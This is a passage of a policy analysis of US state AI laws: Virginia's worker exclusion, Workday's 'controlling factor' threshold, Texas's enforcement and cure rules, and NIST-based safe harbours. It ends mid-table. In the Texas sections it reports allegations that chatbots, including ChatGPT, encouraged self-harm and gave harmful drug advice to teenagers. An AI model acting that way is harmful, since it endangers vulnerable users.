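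Other people fall between these two cases. A warehouse worker who applies for a promotion is seeking a job but already works for the employer. A self-employed driver who asks a bank for a loan to buy a van is acting in a commercial context, so she may have no protection from a biased lending model, even though lending is on the bill's list.

### How the exclusion entered the bill

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored House Bill 2094, sponsored its predecessor, House Bill 747, in 2024. The version she introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), used "consumer" without defining it. A House committee added the privacy act's definition on 5 February 2024 in a substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024).

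| Text | Excludes employment context? | Employment decisions | Criminal justice decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy act | Yes | "Employment opportunities" | "Criminal justice" |
| House Bill 747, January 2024 | "Consumer" not defined | Access to employment | Access to criminal justice |
| House Bill 747, February 2024 | Yes | Access to employment | Access to criminal justice |
| House Bill 2094, as introduced in January 2025 | Yes | Employment, including its "cost or terms" | Parole, probation, pardons and other release |
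| House Bill 2094, as passed | Yes | Access to employment | Parole, probation, pardons and other release |

The exclusion seems to have begun as routine tidying. The bill used "consumer" without defining it, and the privacy act, in the same title of the state code, already contained a definition. The committee did not adapt the rest of the bill to fit. Employment stayed on the list, and companies still had to notify "the individual", rather than the consumer, about a decision.

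House Bill 2094, which Maldonado introduced in January 2025, kept the exclusion, and this time it is harder to call it an oversight. A legislative study group had discussed House Bill 747 in September 2024, and the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Meeting Summary* (2024) records that Maldonado wanted to adjust that bill's definitions. The group's chair told staff to work with her and Senator Lashrecse Aird on new language. The summary does not identify which definitions she wanted to change.

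That version covered "employment", including its cost or terms, which could have applied to pay and perhaps to dismissal. On 27 January a House committee of the Virginia General Assembly cut this to "access to employment". The committee may have deliberately chosen to cover hiring and leave out existing staff. Or it may only have been narrowing the whole list, since it also changed "health care services" to "access to health care services" and dropped cost and terms for every item.

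The effect on workers was public knowledge by mid-February. On 14 February Waller and Austin suggested that definitions like this one could lead other states to see Virginia's approach as "more pragmatic and business-friendly". Two days later EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators, asking them to remove the exclusion "to ensure the bill also protects workers" (EPIC, *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, 2025). The Senate passed the bill three days after the letter with the exclusion still in it.

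The definition was probably included by default and stayed because no group with enough votes wanted to change it. The letter made seven other requests, so some senators may never have considered this one. But the legislature had a specific warning before its final votes, so Virginia's exclusion of workers was more than a copying mistake.

### A narrow vote and a veto

The House passed the bill 51 to 47 on 4 February 2025, and the Senate passed it 21 to 19 on 19 February, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The House accepted the Senate's version the next day, 52 to 46. With such narrow margins, the sponsor may have had little room for an amendment that employers would oppose.

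Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March. He argued in *Governor's Veto* (2025) that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry, objected to the burden on small firms and startups without large legal departments, and predicted that the bill would harm job creation and investment. The House sustained the veto on 2 April.

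The governor's point about small firms had some basis. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes that the bill had no revenue threshold and no exemption for small businesses, whereas Colorado's 2024 act exempted small deployers from much of the paperwork. The governor did not cite the exclusion of workers as a reason for his veto, and the exclusion had not won over the bill's industry critics. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) reports that industry groups urged a veto because they thought the bill would stifle innovation, while EPIC and other advocates opposed it because they thought it had too many exemptions to protect anyone.

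### Parole decisions in a bill that left out government

The bill's list of consequential decisions began with parole, probation, pardons and "any other release from incarceration or court supervision". Parole boards, courts and governors make these decisions. But only a "person doing business in the Commonwealth" could be a deployer, and the bill's definition of "person" excluded "any government or political subdivision". A parole board that relied on a risk score therefore had no duties under the bill.

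The company that sold the score probably had no duties under the bill either. The bill defined a developer as a business whose system is available to "deployers or consumers", and a parole board is neither, so a vendor that supplied only public bodies would fall outside the definition. The parole item might have applied to a private contractor that made release or supervision decisions for the state, but that is a small part of what its wording seems to cover.

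On 27 January, the House committee added "marital status" to the list. This item has the same defect, since courts and public officials decide who is married or divorced.

Part of this mismatch came from privacy law. Virginia's privacy act already listed "criminal justice" among its significant decisions, and House Bill 747 used the same words. That bill did not define "person", and Maldonado told the study group that the bill would not be limited to the public sector. A January 2025 draft replaced "criminal justice" with the longer, more specific list of release decisions, but it also excluded the government bodies that make those decisions.

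Legislators had meanwhile put the public sector into a separate bill, Aird's Senate Bill 1214, which applied to state boards, departments and agencies. That bill would have been the natural place for parole, but parole was listed only in the other bill, which could not regulate parole boards. The Senate committee texts in LegiPlex's *Virginia Senate Bill SB1214 Compare Versions* (2025) do not list it, and neither does the House companion, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), as introduced. Both public-sector bills covered "an essential government service", but release from prison fits that phrase awkwardly.

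Senate Bill 1214 initially had more support than House Bill 2094. It passed the Senate 40 to 0, but Plural Policy's *SB 1214* (2025) shows that it died in the House Appropriations Committee on 18 February, the day before the Senate approved House Bill 2094.

### Repeating and repairing the exclusion

Both public-sector bills also excluded people acting in a commercial or employment context, even though they covered "employment or an employment opportunity" and its cost or terms. The result is stranger than in House Bill 2094, because a state agency deals with people mainly as citizens, patients or students and seldom as customers. Someone applying for a state agency job would have faced the same uncertainty as the applicant in Richmond, and the agency's existing staff would probably have had no protection.

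Colorado avoided the problem in 2024 by defining a consumer as any resident of the state. Its 2026 revision keeps the terms of the state's privacy and AI laws consistent without leaving out workers.

A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly expressly included "hiring, termination, compensation or promotion" in its list of employment decisions, so nobody would need to argue that dismissal is a denial of "access". But those decisions still had to affect a "consumer". To protect the warehouse worker who loses her job, a bill must both list dismissal and define "consumer" to include her.

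## The Workday model bill: how much must the machine decide?

Virginia's House Bill 2094 had to specify not only which decisions it covered and whom it protected, but also how large a part software must play in a decision before the law applies. With too low a threshold, the law covers a spreadsheet that a manager glances at, while too high a threshold lets a company avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Rice and colleagues call this the most debated and difficult question that state legislators face in deciding which AI systems to cover. Workday, which sells human resources software, promoted one of the strictest thresholds, under which a law would apply only if the software is a "controlling factor" in the decision.

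### How the model bill travelled

Workday had a direct interest in how states regulate hiring tools. More than half of the Fortune 500 used its products, and it was defending a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through its software. Workday says the case has no merit.

In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a Workday draft bill, marked confidential, that had apparently circulated widely among state legislators and their aides. Central parts of the draft closely resembled bills introduced in six states within six weeks.

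| State | Introduced in 2024 | Evidence of a link besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | None reported |
| Washington | 8 January | The sponsor worked with Workday |
| Connecticut | 7 February | The sponsor received the model bill and considered it |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | None reported; Workday denies lobbying there on AI |
| Illinois | 8 February | None reported; Workday denies lobbying there on AI |
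| California | 15 February | Workday says it contributed |

In Connecticut, key language in the bill matched Workday's draft "nearly verbatim". James Maroney, the sponsor, told The Record that he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. A Workday executive presented the company's approach to Maroney's multistate working group on 1 March. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had spoken to a California legislator with a similar bill. The California bill was Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930. Contra Costa News' *Bill Seeks to Eliminate Bias in AI Decision Making* (2024) quotes Workday as saying it was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

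Workday therefore had a part in at least three of the bills, but this doesn't prove that it wrote the threshold. An earlier bill by Bauer-Kahan already had the "controlling factor" clause in spring 2023, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023). The Record does not date Workday's draft, so the company may have taken the clause from California. The committee traced AB 331 to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and did not name Workday among the bill's supporters. Workday could still have advised on the bill privately, because it says it has worked on AI regulation since 2019.

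Unlike Workday's model bill, AB 331 would also have let injured people sue. Fortune (2024) reports that Workday endorsed California's proposal after legislators removed that right.

The Record compares the campaign to Amazon's earlier role in writing privacy legislation, which several states then used as a model. The comparison is about lobbying methods, and The Record does not trace any clause in Workday's draft to a privacy act.

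Workday did not succeed everywhere. Its vice president Chandler Morse urged Maryland legislators in October 2023 to settle on a common model, but no Maryland bill had followed by the time of the investigation. Opponents have used the company's name loosely. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide from the communications workers' union CWA, lists Colorado among eleven states with "Workday Bills", but elsewhere recommends Colorado's 2024 act as an example of pro-worker legislation.

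### What the clause covers

The clause in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2023) limits the bill to AI tools that someone has "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or be "a controlling factor" in making them. Two bills in the Illinois General Assembly, one from 2024 and one from February 2025, have the same wording.

The clause sets two conditions, one on how much the tool contributes to the decision and the other on what its maker or modifier meant it to do. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to reject applicants might fall outside the clause, even if the chatbot makes every decision, because nobody marketed it for hiring.

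California's AB 331 did not define "controlling". The Record quotes the template as using "the controlling factor", while the Washington and Illinois bills use "a controlling factor". Several factors in a decision can each be "a" controlling factor, but "the" controlling factor suggests that the software must outweigh everything else.

### The older threshold in privacy law

The GDPR has had a threshold of this kind since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for a human to intervene.

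Article 22 can still apply when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

American privacy acts differ on how much of a decision must be automated. Virginia's and Colorado's let residents opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" significant decisions, even if those decisions aren't solely automated. Colorado's privacy rules, however, let a controller refuse an opt-out if a human meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change the result. Connecticut's 2022 act covered only "solely automated decisions". California's privacy agency first proposed to cover technology that would "facilitate" human decisions, then technology that would "substantially facilitate" them. Its final rules, from 2025,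 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

Workday's threshold resembles these tests in structure, because it too depends on how much of the decision a human makes. But the wording differs, and no drafter has confirmed copying the tests. AB 331 is evidence against copying. It used "controlling factor" to define the tools it covered, and a separate provision, close to Article 22, let people ask for an alternative to decisions made "solely based" on a tool's output. The drafters evidently saw the two thresholds as different, with "controlling factor" the broader one.

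The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from the GDPR, but Rice and colleagues do not trace the tests for the machine's role to the GDPR. At most, the record suggests that privacy law supplied the wording for which decisions matter, and AI legislators then argued separately over how much of the decision the software must make.

### Three later thresholds

Maroney's own bill soon moved to a lower threshold, "substantial factor", which Colorado adopted in 2024. California's AB 2930 had switched to the same term by June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). It had also dropped the requirement that the tool be developed or marketed for such decisions. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes to the bill, though the new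 threshold may not have been the change it objected to most.

| Law or bill | Term | How much the software must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Workday clause | Controlling factor | Not defined |
| Colorado 2024 | Substantial factor | It assists in the decision and could alter the outcome |
| Virginia 2025 | Substantial factor, by way of "principal basis" | It could alter the outcome, and no human reviews or meaningfully considers its output |
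| Colorado 2026 | Materially influence | It is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |

Virginia kept Colorado's term but defined it more narrowly, so the same term set a higher threshold. Colorado's definition included any AI output used as "a basis" for a decision about a consumer. Virginia's required the output to be "the principal basis", which it defined as using the output without human involvement.

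Colorado's 2026 wording probably came from the state's own negotiations, because the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's framework (2026) defines covered technology in the same words as the act.

### A recruiter who reads 20 of 500 applications

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job, and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20, interviews five people and hires one. The company rejects the applicant ranked 300th without anyone there having read her application.

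In any ordinary sense, the ranking controlled what happened to her and to the other 479 people whose applications no one read. Under Workday's clause, the employer could still argue that the law doesn't apply, because the vendor sold the software to help recruiters prioritise, and a recruiter chose whom to hire after reading 20 applications carefully. The clause depends on what the tool was made, marketed or modified to do, so it may not matter that this recruiter never reads past number 20.

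The applicant would have a better case under Article 22. The employer would again point to the recruiter, but the recruiter's only decision about her was to accept the cut-off. The SCHUFA judgment also suggests that a court would look at how heavily the employer relied on the ranking. The profiling opt-outs in Virginia's and Colorado's privacy acts would not help her, because those acts do not count job applicants as consumers.

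Colorado's 2024 act would have covered the ranking easily, because the ranking was capable of altering the outcome and the employer used it as a basis for deciding whom to consider. The act also based coverage on what a system does "when deployed", so the vendor's marketing would not have settled whether the act applied.

Virginia's bill is the hardest to apply. No human reviewed the applications ranked below 20, so the ranking was the principal basis of the decision for those applicants. For the top 20, the recruiter's reading probably counts as meaningful consideration. The same software therefore meets the bill's test for only 480 of the applicants. The bill also required that a system be "specifically intended" to decide autonomously or to be a substantial factor, and it excluded a system intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". The vendor would argue that sorting applications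 for a recruiter is such a task.

Virginia's exclusion for preparatory tasks is one of four that closely match a list in the European Union's AI Act. Under the EU act, however, a system in a high-risk area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Virginia's bill lacked that safeguard, which would probably have covered software that ranks applicants.

*Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, took "principal basis" to mean that a system operates without human oversight. The bill's text is somewhat broader, because it also covers cases where a recruiter looks at the output but gives it no meaningful consideration. The governor vetoed the bill, but its wording reappeared in a later Washington State bill, House Bill 2157, which also covers systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision.

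Colorado's 2026 act is the clearest about software that ranks applicants. It lists "ranking" among the ways software can affect an outcome. The act exempts a tool that only summarises or organises applications, but not one whose ranking materially influences the result. The applicant can therefore ask for a human to reconsider her application, but 479 other people can ask too. The employer might refuse most of these requests by arguing that so many reviews are not commercially reasonable.

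### Exemption by self-description

Matthew Scherer, who works on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Washington legislators that a company could escape House Bill 1951 by calling its software's output a "recommendation". Even if a human approved every recommendation or was reluctant to contradict them, the tool would not count as one designed to make final decisions (Scherer (2024), in *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951*). The Nexus of Privacy's *Testimony opposing Washington HB 1951, weak algorithmic discrimination legislation* adds that a developer could avoid the bill's definition by marketing a tool for a range of purposes.

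Scherer also objected that job discrimination law uses a lower threshold. An employer breaks that law if race or sex is a "motivating factor" in a decision, even alongside other factors. The comparison is not exact, because "motivating factor" describes the role of a person's race or sex, while "controlling factor" describes the role of a tool. A narrow AI law would leave existing discrimination claims in place but deprive claimants of information that could help prove them.

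Secrecy makes the problem worse. A company that decides its tool is not a controlling factor has no duty to tell applicants about it, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the tool ranked her, so she can't dispute how the company classified it. Scherer asked how the attorney general would know which companies to ask for impact assessments.

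New York City's experience suggests that this is a practical concern. Its law on hiring algorithms covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a lower threshold than the Workday bill's. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 published audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and some may have broken the law, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from employers that decided for themselves that their tools were exempt.

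Workday told The Record that the law should treat a decision that software controls differently from one where "an informed human is in the loop", stays in charge and answers for the result. It also defended impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and pointed to enforcement by California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department. Assessments cannot stop companies from exempting themselves, because a company has to write one only if it accepts that the law covers its tool.

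Workday's distinction has a sound basis. Industry representatives warned that a threshold as low as "facilitating" decisions could cover calculators and scheduling tools. A recruiter who reads every application and also looks at a score relies less on the software than one who reads only the applications it selects. But Workday's clause does not distinguish between them, because it depends on the tool's design and marketing, not on how the recruiter uses it.

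### What people do with automated advice

Both sides make assumptions about how people treat a machine's recommendations. Scherer told the legislators that people often defer to such systems even when they know nothing about how accurate the systems are, but his testimony cited no studies.

Experiments give him considerable support. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better.

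*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in hiring. The study asked 528 people to screen résumés with help from simulated AI that favoured candidates of certain races. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI, in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not recruiters making real hires, so the size of the effect may differ at an actual company.

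People do not always defer to algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. A person involved in a decision can therefore have real control over it, as Workday says, but their presence does not prove that they do.

These findings matter most for the 20 applications the recruiter reads, since their rank may affect how she judges them. They matter less for the other 480, because even a careful recruiter can't correct the ranking of applications she never opens.

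Colorado's 2026 rule against reviewers defaulting to the software's output addresses this deference, but it may be hard to enforce. A reviewer who agrees with the software 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the software may be right. The act does not specifically require the employer to record how often reviewers overrule the software or how long they spend on each case, figures that would help an attorney general tell the difference.

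## Texas: enforcement rules taken from privacy law

An attorney general can use figures on how often reviewers overrule software only if the law lets the state demand them and act on them. On both points, Texas's AI act closely follows the state's privacy act.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, House Bill 149 of 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had first filed a broader bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 act and required impact assessments. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) attributes that bill's failure to industry pushback and the Trump administration's pro-innovation stance. The act that passed mainly bans intentional harm. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Government agencies and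 health care providers must also disclose some uses of AI.

These bans are narrower than the problem legislators heard about. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, witnesses warned of systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions".

### The two enforcement chapters compared

The AI act's enforcement chapter appears to come from the *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act*, House Bill 4 of 2023.

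| Subject | Privacy act (2023) | AI act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney general only | Attorney general; licensing agencies may add sanctions afterwards |
| When the state may demand information | Reasonable cause to believe there is a violation | A complaint through the attorney general's website |
| Cure period | 30 days, with no expiry date | 60 days, with no expiry date |
| Proof of cure | Written statement, including that the company told the consumer | Written statement, with no need to tell the consumer |
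| Penalty per violation | Up to $7,500 | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable; $80,000 to $200,000 if not |
| Penalty for continuing | None specified | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |
| Private suits | Barred | Barred, in nearly the same words |

The AI act also amends the privacy act and cites it for the definition of a "dark pattern", a manipulative interface design. No drafter has confirmed copying the enforcement chapter, but the drafters were clearly working with the privacy act.

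Lawmakers changed the rules on investigations more than the other enforcement rules. Both the privacy act and the AI act let the attorney general issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over information before any lawsuit. But under the AI act, the office must first receive a complaint. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that the attorney general can still use violations found while investigating under other state laws.

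The complaint requirement works poorly for AI, because people often don't know that software judged them, and the act doesn't require landlords or lenders to tell them. A job applicant may not be entitled to complain, since the act's definition of "consumer" has the same employment exclusion as Virginia's. But the act doesn't require the complainant to be the victim, so a Texan who reads about a harmful system in a newspaper could presumably report it.

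The late deadline for the complaint form made matters worse. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put it online, eight months after the act took effect. The privacy act's form was due the day that act took effect.

Unlike the AI act, the privacy act requires controllers to write a data protection assessment for risky processing, and the attorney general can demand it. Under the AI act, the attorney general can ask for performance metrics, known limitations, "high-level" descriptions of the system and its data, and other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. A company that kept no records may have little to send, so Driscoll advises companies to start keeping records in these categories.

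One sentence in the AI act presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. Colorado's 2024 act had both a duty of reasonable care and a similar presumption, so the sentence may be a remnant of Capriglione's first bill.

### What a cure period assumes

A cure period makes sense if a violation is still going on when the state's notice arrives and the company can reverse it. A privacy policy that leaves out the right to delete data meets both conditions. The company can add a paragraph explaining the right, and residents can then use it.

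The Texas AI act partly accounts for violations that don't fit this pattern by setting a much higher penalty for "uncurable" ones. But it doesn't define "uncurable," and a court decides which penalty applies only after the attorney general has sued. The attorney general must also give notice and wait sixty days before suing, even when the violation can't be cured. When Connecticut's privacy act still required a cure period, by contrast, the attorney general had to offer one only after determining that a cure was possible.

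Suppose a clinic uses AI to help diagnose patients and doesn't tell them. The cure period works fairly well here, because the clinic can start giving the notice within days. But its earlier patients are worse off than they would be under the privacy act, which requires a company to confirm that it has told the affected consumer about the fix, if it has her contact details. The AI act doesn't require this, so the clinic could cure the violation without writing to anyone it had already treated.

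Suppose a landlord deliberately sets its screening software to reject applicants from one ethnic group. Other tenants have moved into the apartments by the time the attorney general's notice arrives. The landlord then removes the setting, changes its policy and sends the required statement.

Whether that counts as a cure depends on what the violation was. The act bans deploying a system with discriminatory intent, so the landlord could argue that the violation was the deployment, which has ended, and that the attorney general therefore can't sue. The state would reply that each rejection was a completed violation that nobody can undo. The state has the better argument, because the higher penalty would have little purpose if ending a deployment always cured the violation. Under either reading, a rejected applicant doesn't get her flat, although she could still sue under existing housing discrimination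 law.

In the third case, a chatbot encourages a teenager to injure himself, and he does. The company may be able to retrain the model within a week, but it can't reverse the injury. If the company refuses to change the chatbot, the sixty-day wait becomes dangerous. The wait applies to any action under the act, including a request for an injunction, so the attorney general couldn't use the act to ask a court to stop the chatbot until the sixty days had passed.

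The state's main difficulty in that case may be proving intent, rather than the cure period. The attorney general would have to prove that the company developed or deployed the chatbot in a way that intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm. A company that only wanted to keep users talking probably had no such aim. Discrimination cases raise the same difficulty, because most makers of biased software, unlike the landlord, do not intend to discriminate. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

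### What Connecticut's figures show

Connecticut has published unusually detailed information on cure periods because its legislature required the attorney general to report on them. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) covers the first six months of the state's privacy act. The office had sent over a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies with faults such as missing disclosures and broken links. Several companies made changes quickly, including one that claimed to be too small for the act to cover.

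The legislature asked how many violations companies had cured, but the office could not say with certainty. Every case needed follow-up, and some companies made changes that did not fully resolve the office's concerns.

The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) says that the office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies and that nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. This is good evidence that a warning works when a company can fix the problem by editing its website, but weaker evidence that guaranteeing a warning makes companies comply before they receive one. The office was still finding privacy policies that companies had not updated for years, and a company that is guaranteed a warning has some reason to wait for it.

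The slowest known cure led to the Connecticut Attorney General's first settlement under the state's data privacy act. According to Mintz's *No More Warnings* (2025), the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork received a cure notice on 9 November 2023, which gave it sixty days to fix a privacy policy that was hard to read, left out important rights and included tools that didn't work. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) states that TicketNetwork finished the fixes in December 2024 and paid the state $85,000.

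Connecticut's right to cure ended on 1 January 2025, and Colorado's privacy act ended its own on the same date.

The Connecticut office's experience with children's privacy is more relevant to AI. In the first year of new rules on minors' data, which also restrict designs that keep children online, the office sent only two violation notices. It relied more on requests for information because, it said, many of the problems were complex and "not easily 'fixed.'" One continuing investigation concerns a company whose chatbot platform allegedly harmed minors through its design.

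### Texas sues, but under other laws

Texas enforces its technology laws vigorously. The Texas Lawbook's *Texas Emerges as a Leading Force in State Privacy Law Enforcement* describes a January 2025 suit under the privacy act against the insurer Allstate and its analytics subsidiary Arity, which allegedly collected and sold people's location data without consent. In its largest privacy case, the state used an older biometric data statute, which also bars private suits. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims that it had used facial recognition without consent. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025) calls this the largest privacy settlement an attorney general had ever secured.

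That settlement is strong evidence that an attorney general with exclusive powers can win large cases. The AI act, however, narrowed the biometric statute by exempting the use of biometric data to develop and train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person.

Driscoll found in June 2026 that nobody had yet been sued or penalized under the AI act itself. The act may still have had an effect, because companies may have cured violations after receiving notices. But the Texas act, unlike Connecticut's privacy act, doesn't require the attorney general to publish a count of such cases.

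The state's biggest AI case so far doesn't use the AI act either. On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the other under a law on children's online safety. The petition alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", yet neither count is based on the AI act's ban on encouraging self-harm, which is one of the act's main bans.

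The older law has advantages for the state. Driscoll notes that a violation of the deceptive practices act is easier to prove than the intent the AI act requires. The state also asked for a temporary injunction as part of the suit, whereas the AI act would have required it to give notice and wait sixty days first. The older law's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, well below the AI act's $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured. But the state may be able to count many more violations if each misleading statement is a separate violation.

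No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company works with experts to "mitigate risks and build additional safeguards" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

Paxton has used the deceptive practices act in the same way against other technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp filed within a few days of each other in May 2026.

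### Should only the state enforce?

The main argument for exclusive enforcement is consistency. No court has yet interpreted some of the phrases in the AI act, and a single office can apply them the same way to every company. Private plaintiffs would bring cases on many theories, and companies might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. Duane Morris' *Texas' New AI Law Is Now in Effect* notes that the bar on private suits also rules out class actions under the act.

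Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Texas's Genomic Act, a law on genetic data, lets residents harmed by a violation sue for up to $5,000 per violation, plus attorneys' fees. If the AI act offered the same sum for every missing notice without requiring proof of harm, a clinic that left the notice out for 10,000 patients could face claims of up to $50 million. The legislature could allow private suits and avoid that result by requiring proof of harm, as the Genomic Act does.

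The first argument against exclusive enforcement is that the attorney general's office has limited staff. Connecticut's privacy act funded two more lawyers, which brought the attorney general's privacy team to six. The office struggled to hire a technologist under the state's existing job classifications. The team also reviews data breach notices, and it received more than 1,830 of them in 2025. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas has hired outside lawyers for much of its high-profile technology litigation, including the OpenAI case. Outside lawyers make large cases possible, but a law firm is less likely to be interested in a case against one landlord with eighty employees.

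An attorney general's priorities can also be political. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund his campaign. Klibanoff reports that Texas had taken no action against Musk over his chatbot Grok, which critics said let users make sexual deepfakes, including of children. California's attorney general had opened an investigation. This doesn't prove that Paxton chose his targets for political reasons, but if he declines to enforce the AI act against a company, Texans can't enforce it themselves.

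Victims also receive no money under the act. Penalties go to the state, and the attorney general can otherwise seek only an injunction and the costs of the case. Victims can't base a lawsuit on a violation of the act, though they can still sue under other laws. The parents of a Texas teenager did so over his death, alleging that he had followed ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs.

Victims can be compensated even when only the state can enforce a law. Connecticut treats a violation of its privacy act as an unfair trade practice, which lets the attorney general seek restitution. Texas could add a similar power to its AI act without allowing private suits, but its legislature has no regular session until 2027, according to Holland & Knight.

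## Following a NIST framework as a legal defence

When a state sues a company under an AI act, the company may be able to defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised standard. The standard usually comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance but doesn't regulate companies. Legislators had already tried this kind of protection, called a safe harbour, in data breach law.

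### The Ohio act

The Ohio Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a legal defence when they are sued after a data breach. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, some of NIST's more detailed publications, and the controls of the non-profit Center for Internet Security. A company subject to certain federal security rules, such as a hospital under HIPAA, can rely on those instead. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

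The programme must guard against anticipated threats and against the kind of access that leads to identity theft or fraud. Its proper scale depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools.

A company that meets these conditions has an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the company proves it. The defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security led to a breach. Burgess, in *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, points out that it doesn't cover claims based on a contract or a statute. The act also doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company that ignores the frameworks doesn't violate it.

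Other states adopted variations of Ohio's law. The law firm Locke Lord (2021) describes the 2021 Connecticut and Utah acts as generally modelled on it. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) explains that Utah also accepts a company's own "reasonable security program", but withholds the defence from a company that knew of a threat and did nothing. Connecticut protects companies only from punitive damages. Its legislators settled on this limit after trial lawyers objected to a full defence, according to Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*.

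Iowa's 2023 law gives a company the defence only if it spends at least as much on its security programme as the maximum probable loss it calculates. A 2025 Texas law, separate from the state's AI act, protects firms with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

Some newer laws don't require a company to follow any framework. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists Tennessee and Nebraska, which protect a company from class actions over a breach unless the company was at least grossly negligent. Oklahoma's law, in force since January 2026, requires "reasonable safeguards" and proper notice of the breach.

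### From security to privacy to AI

Tennessee also applied Ohio's approach to privacy law. Its Information Protection Act of 2023, which is separate from its class action law, gives a company an affirmative defence if its written privacy programme reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework. The wording is close to Ohio's, including the requirement to create, maintain and comply with the programme, but that alone doesn't prove the drafters copied Ohio.

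The AI acts and bills name a different document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023. They resemble the Ohio act more in structure than in wording, and they give the framework several legal effects.

| Law or bill | What the company must show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
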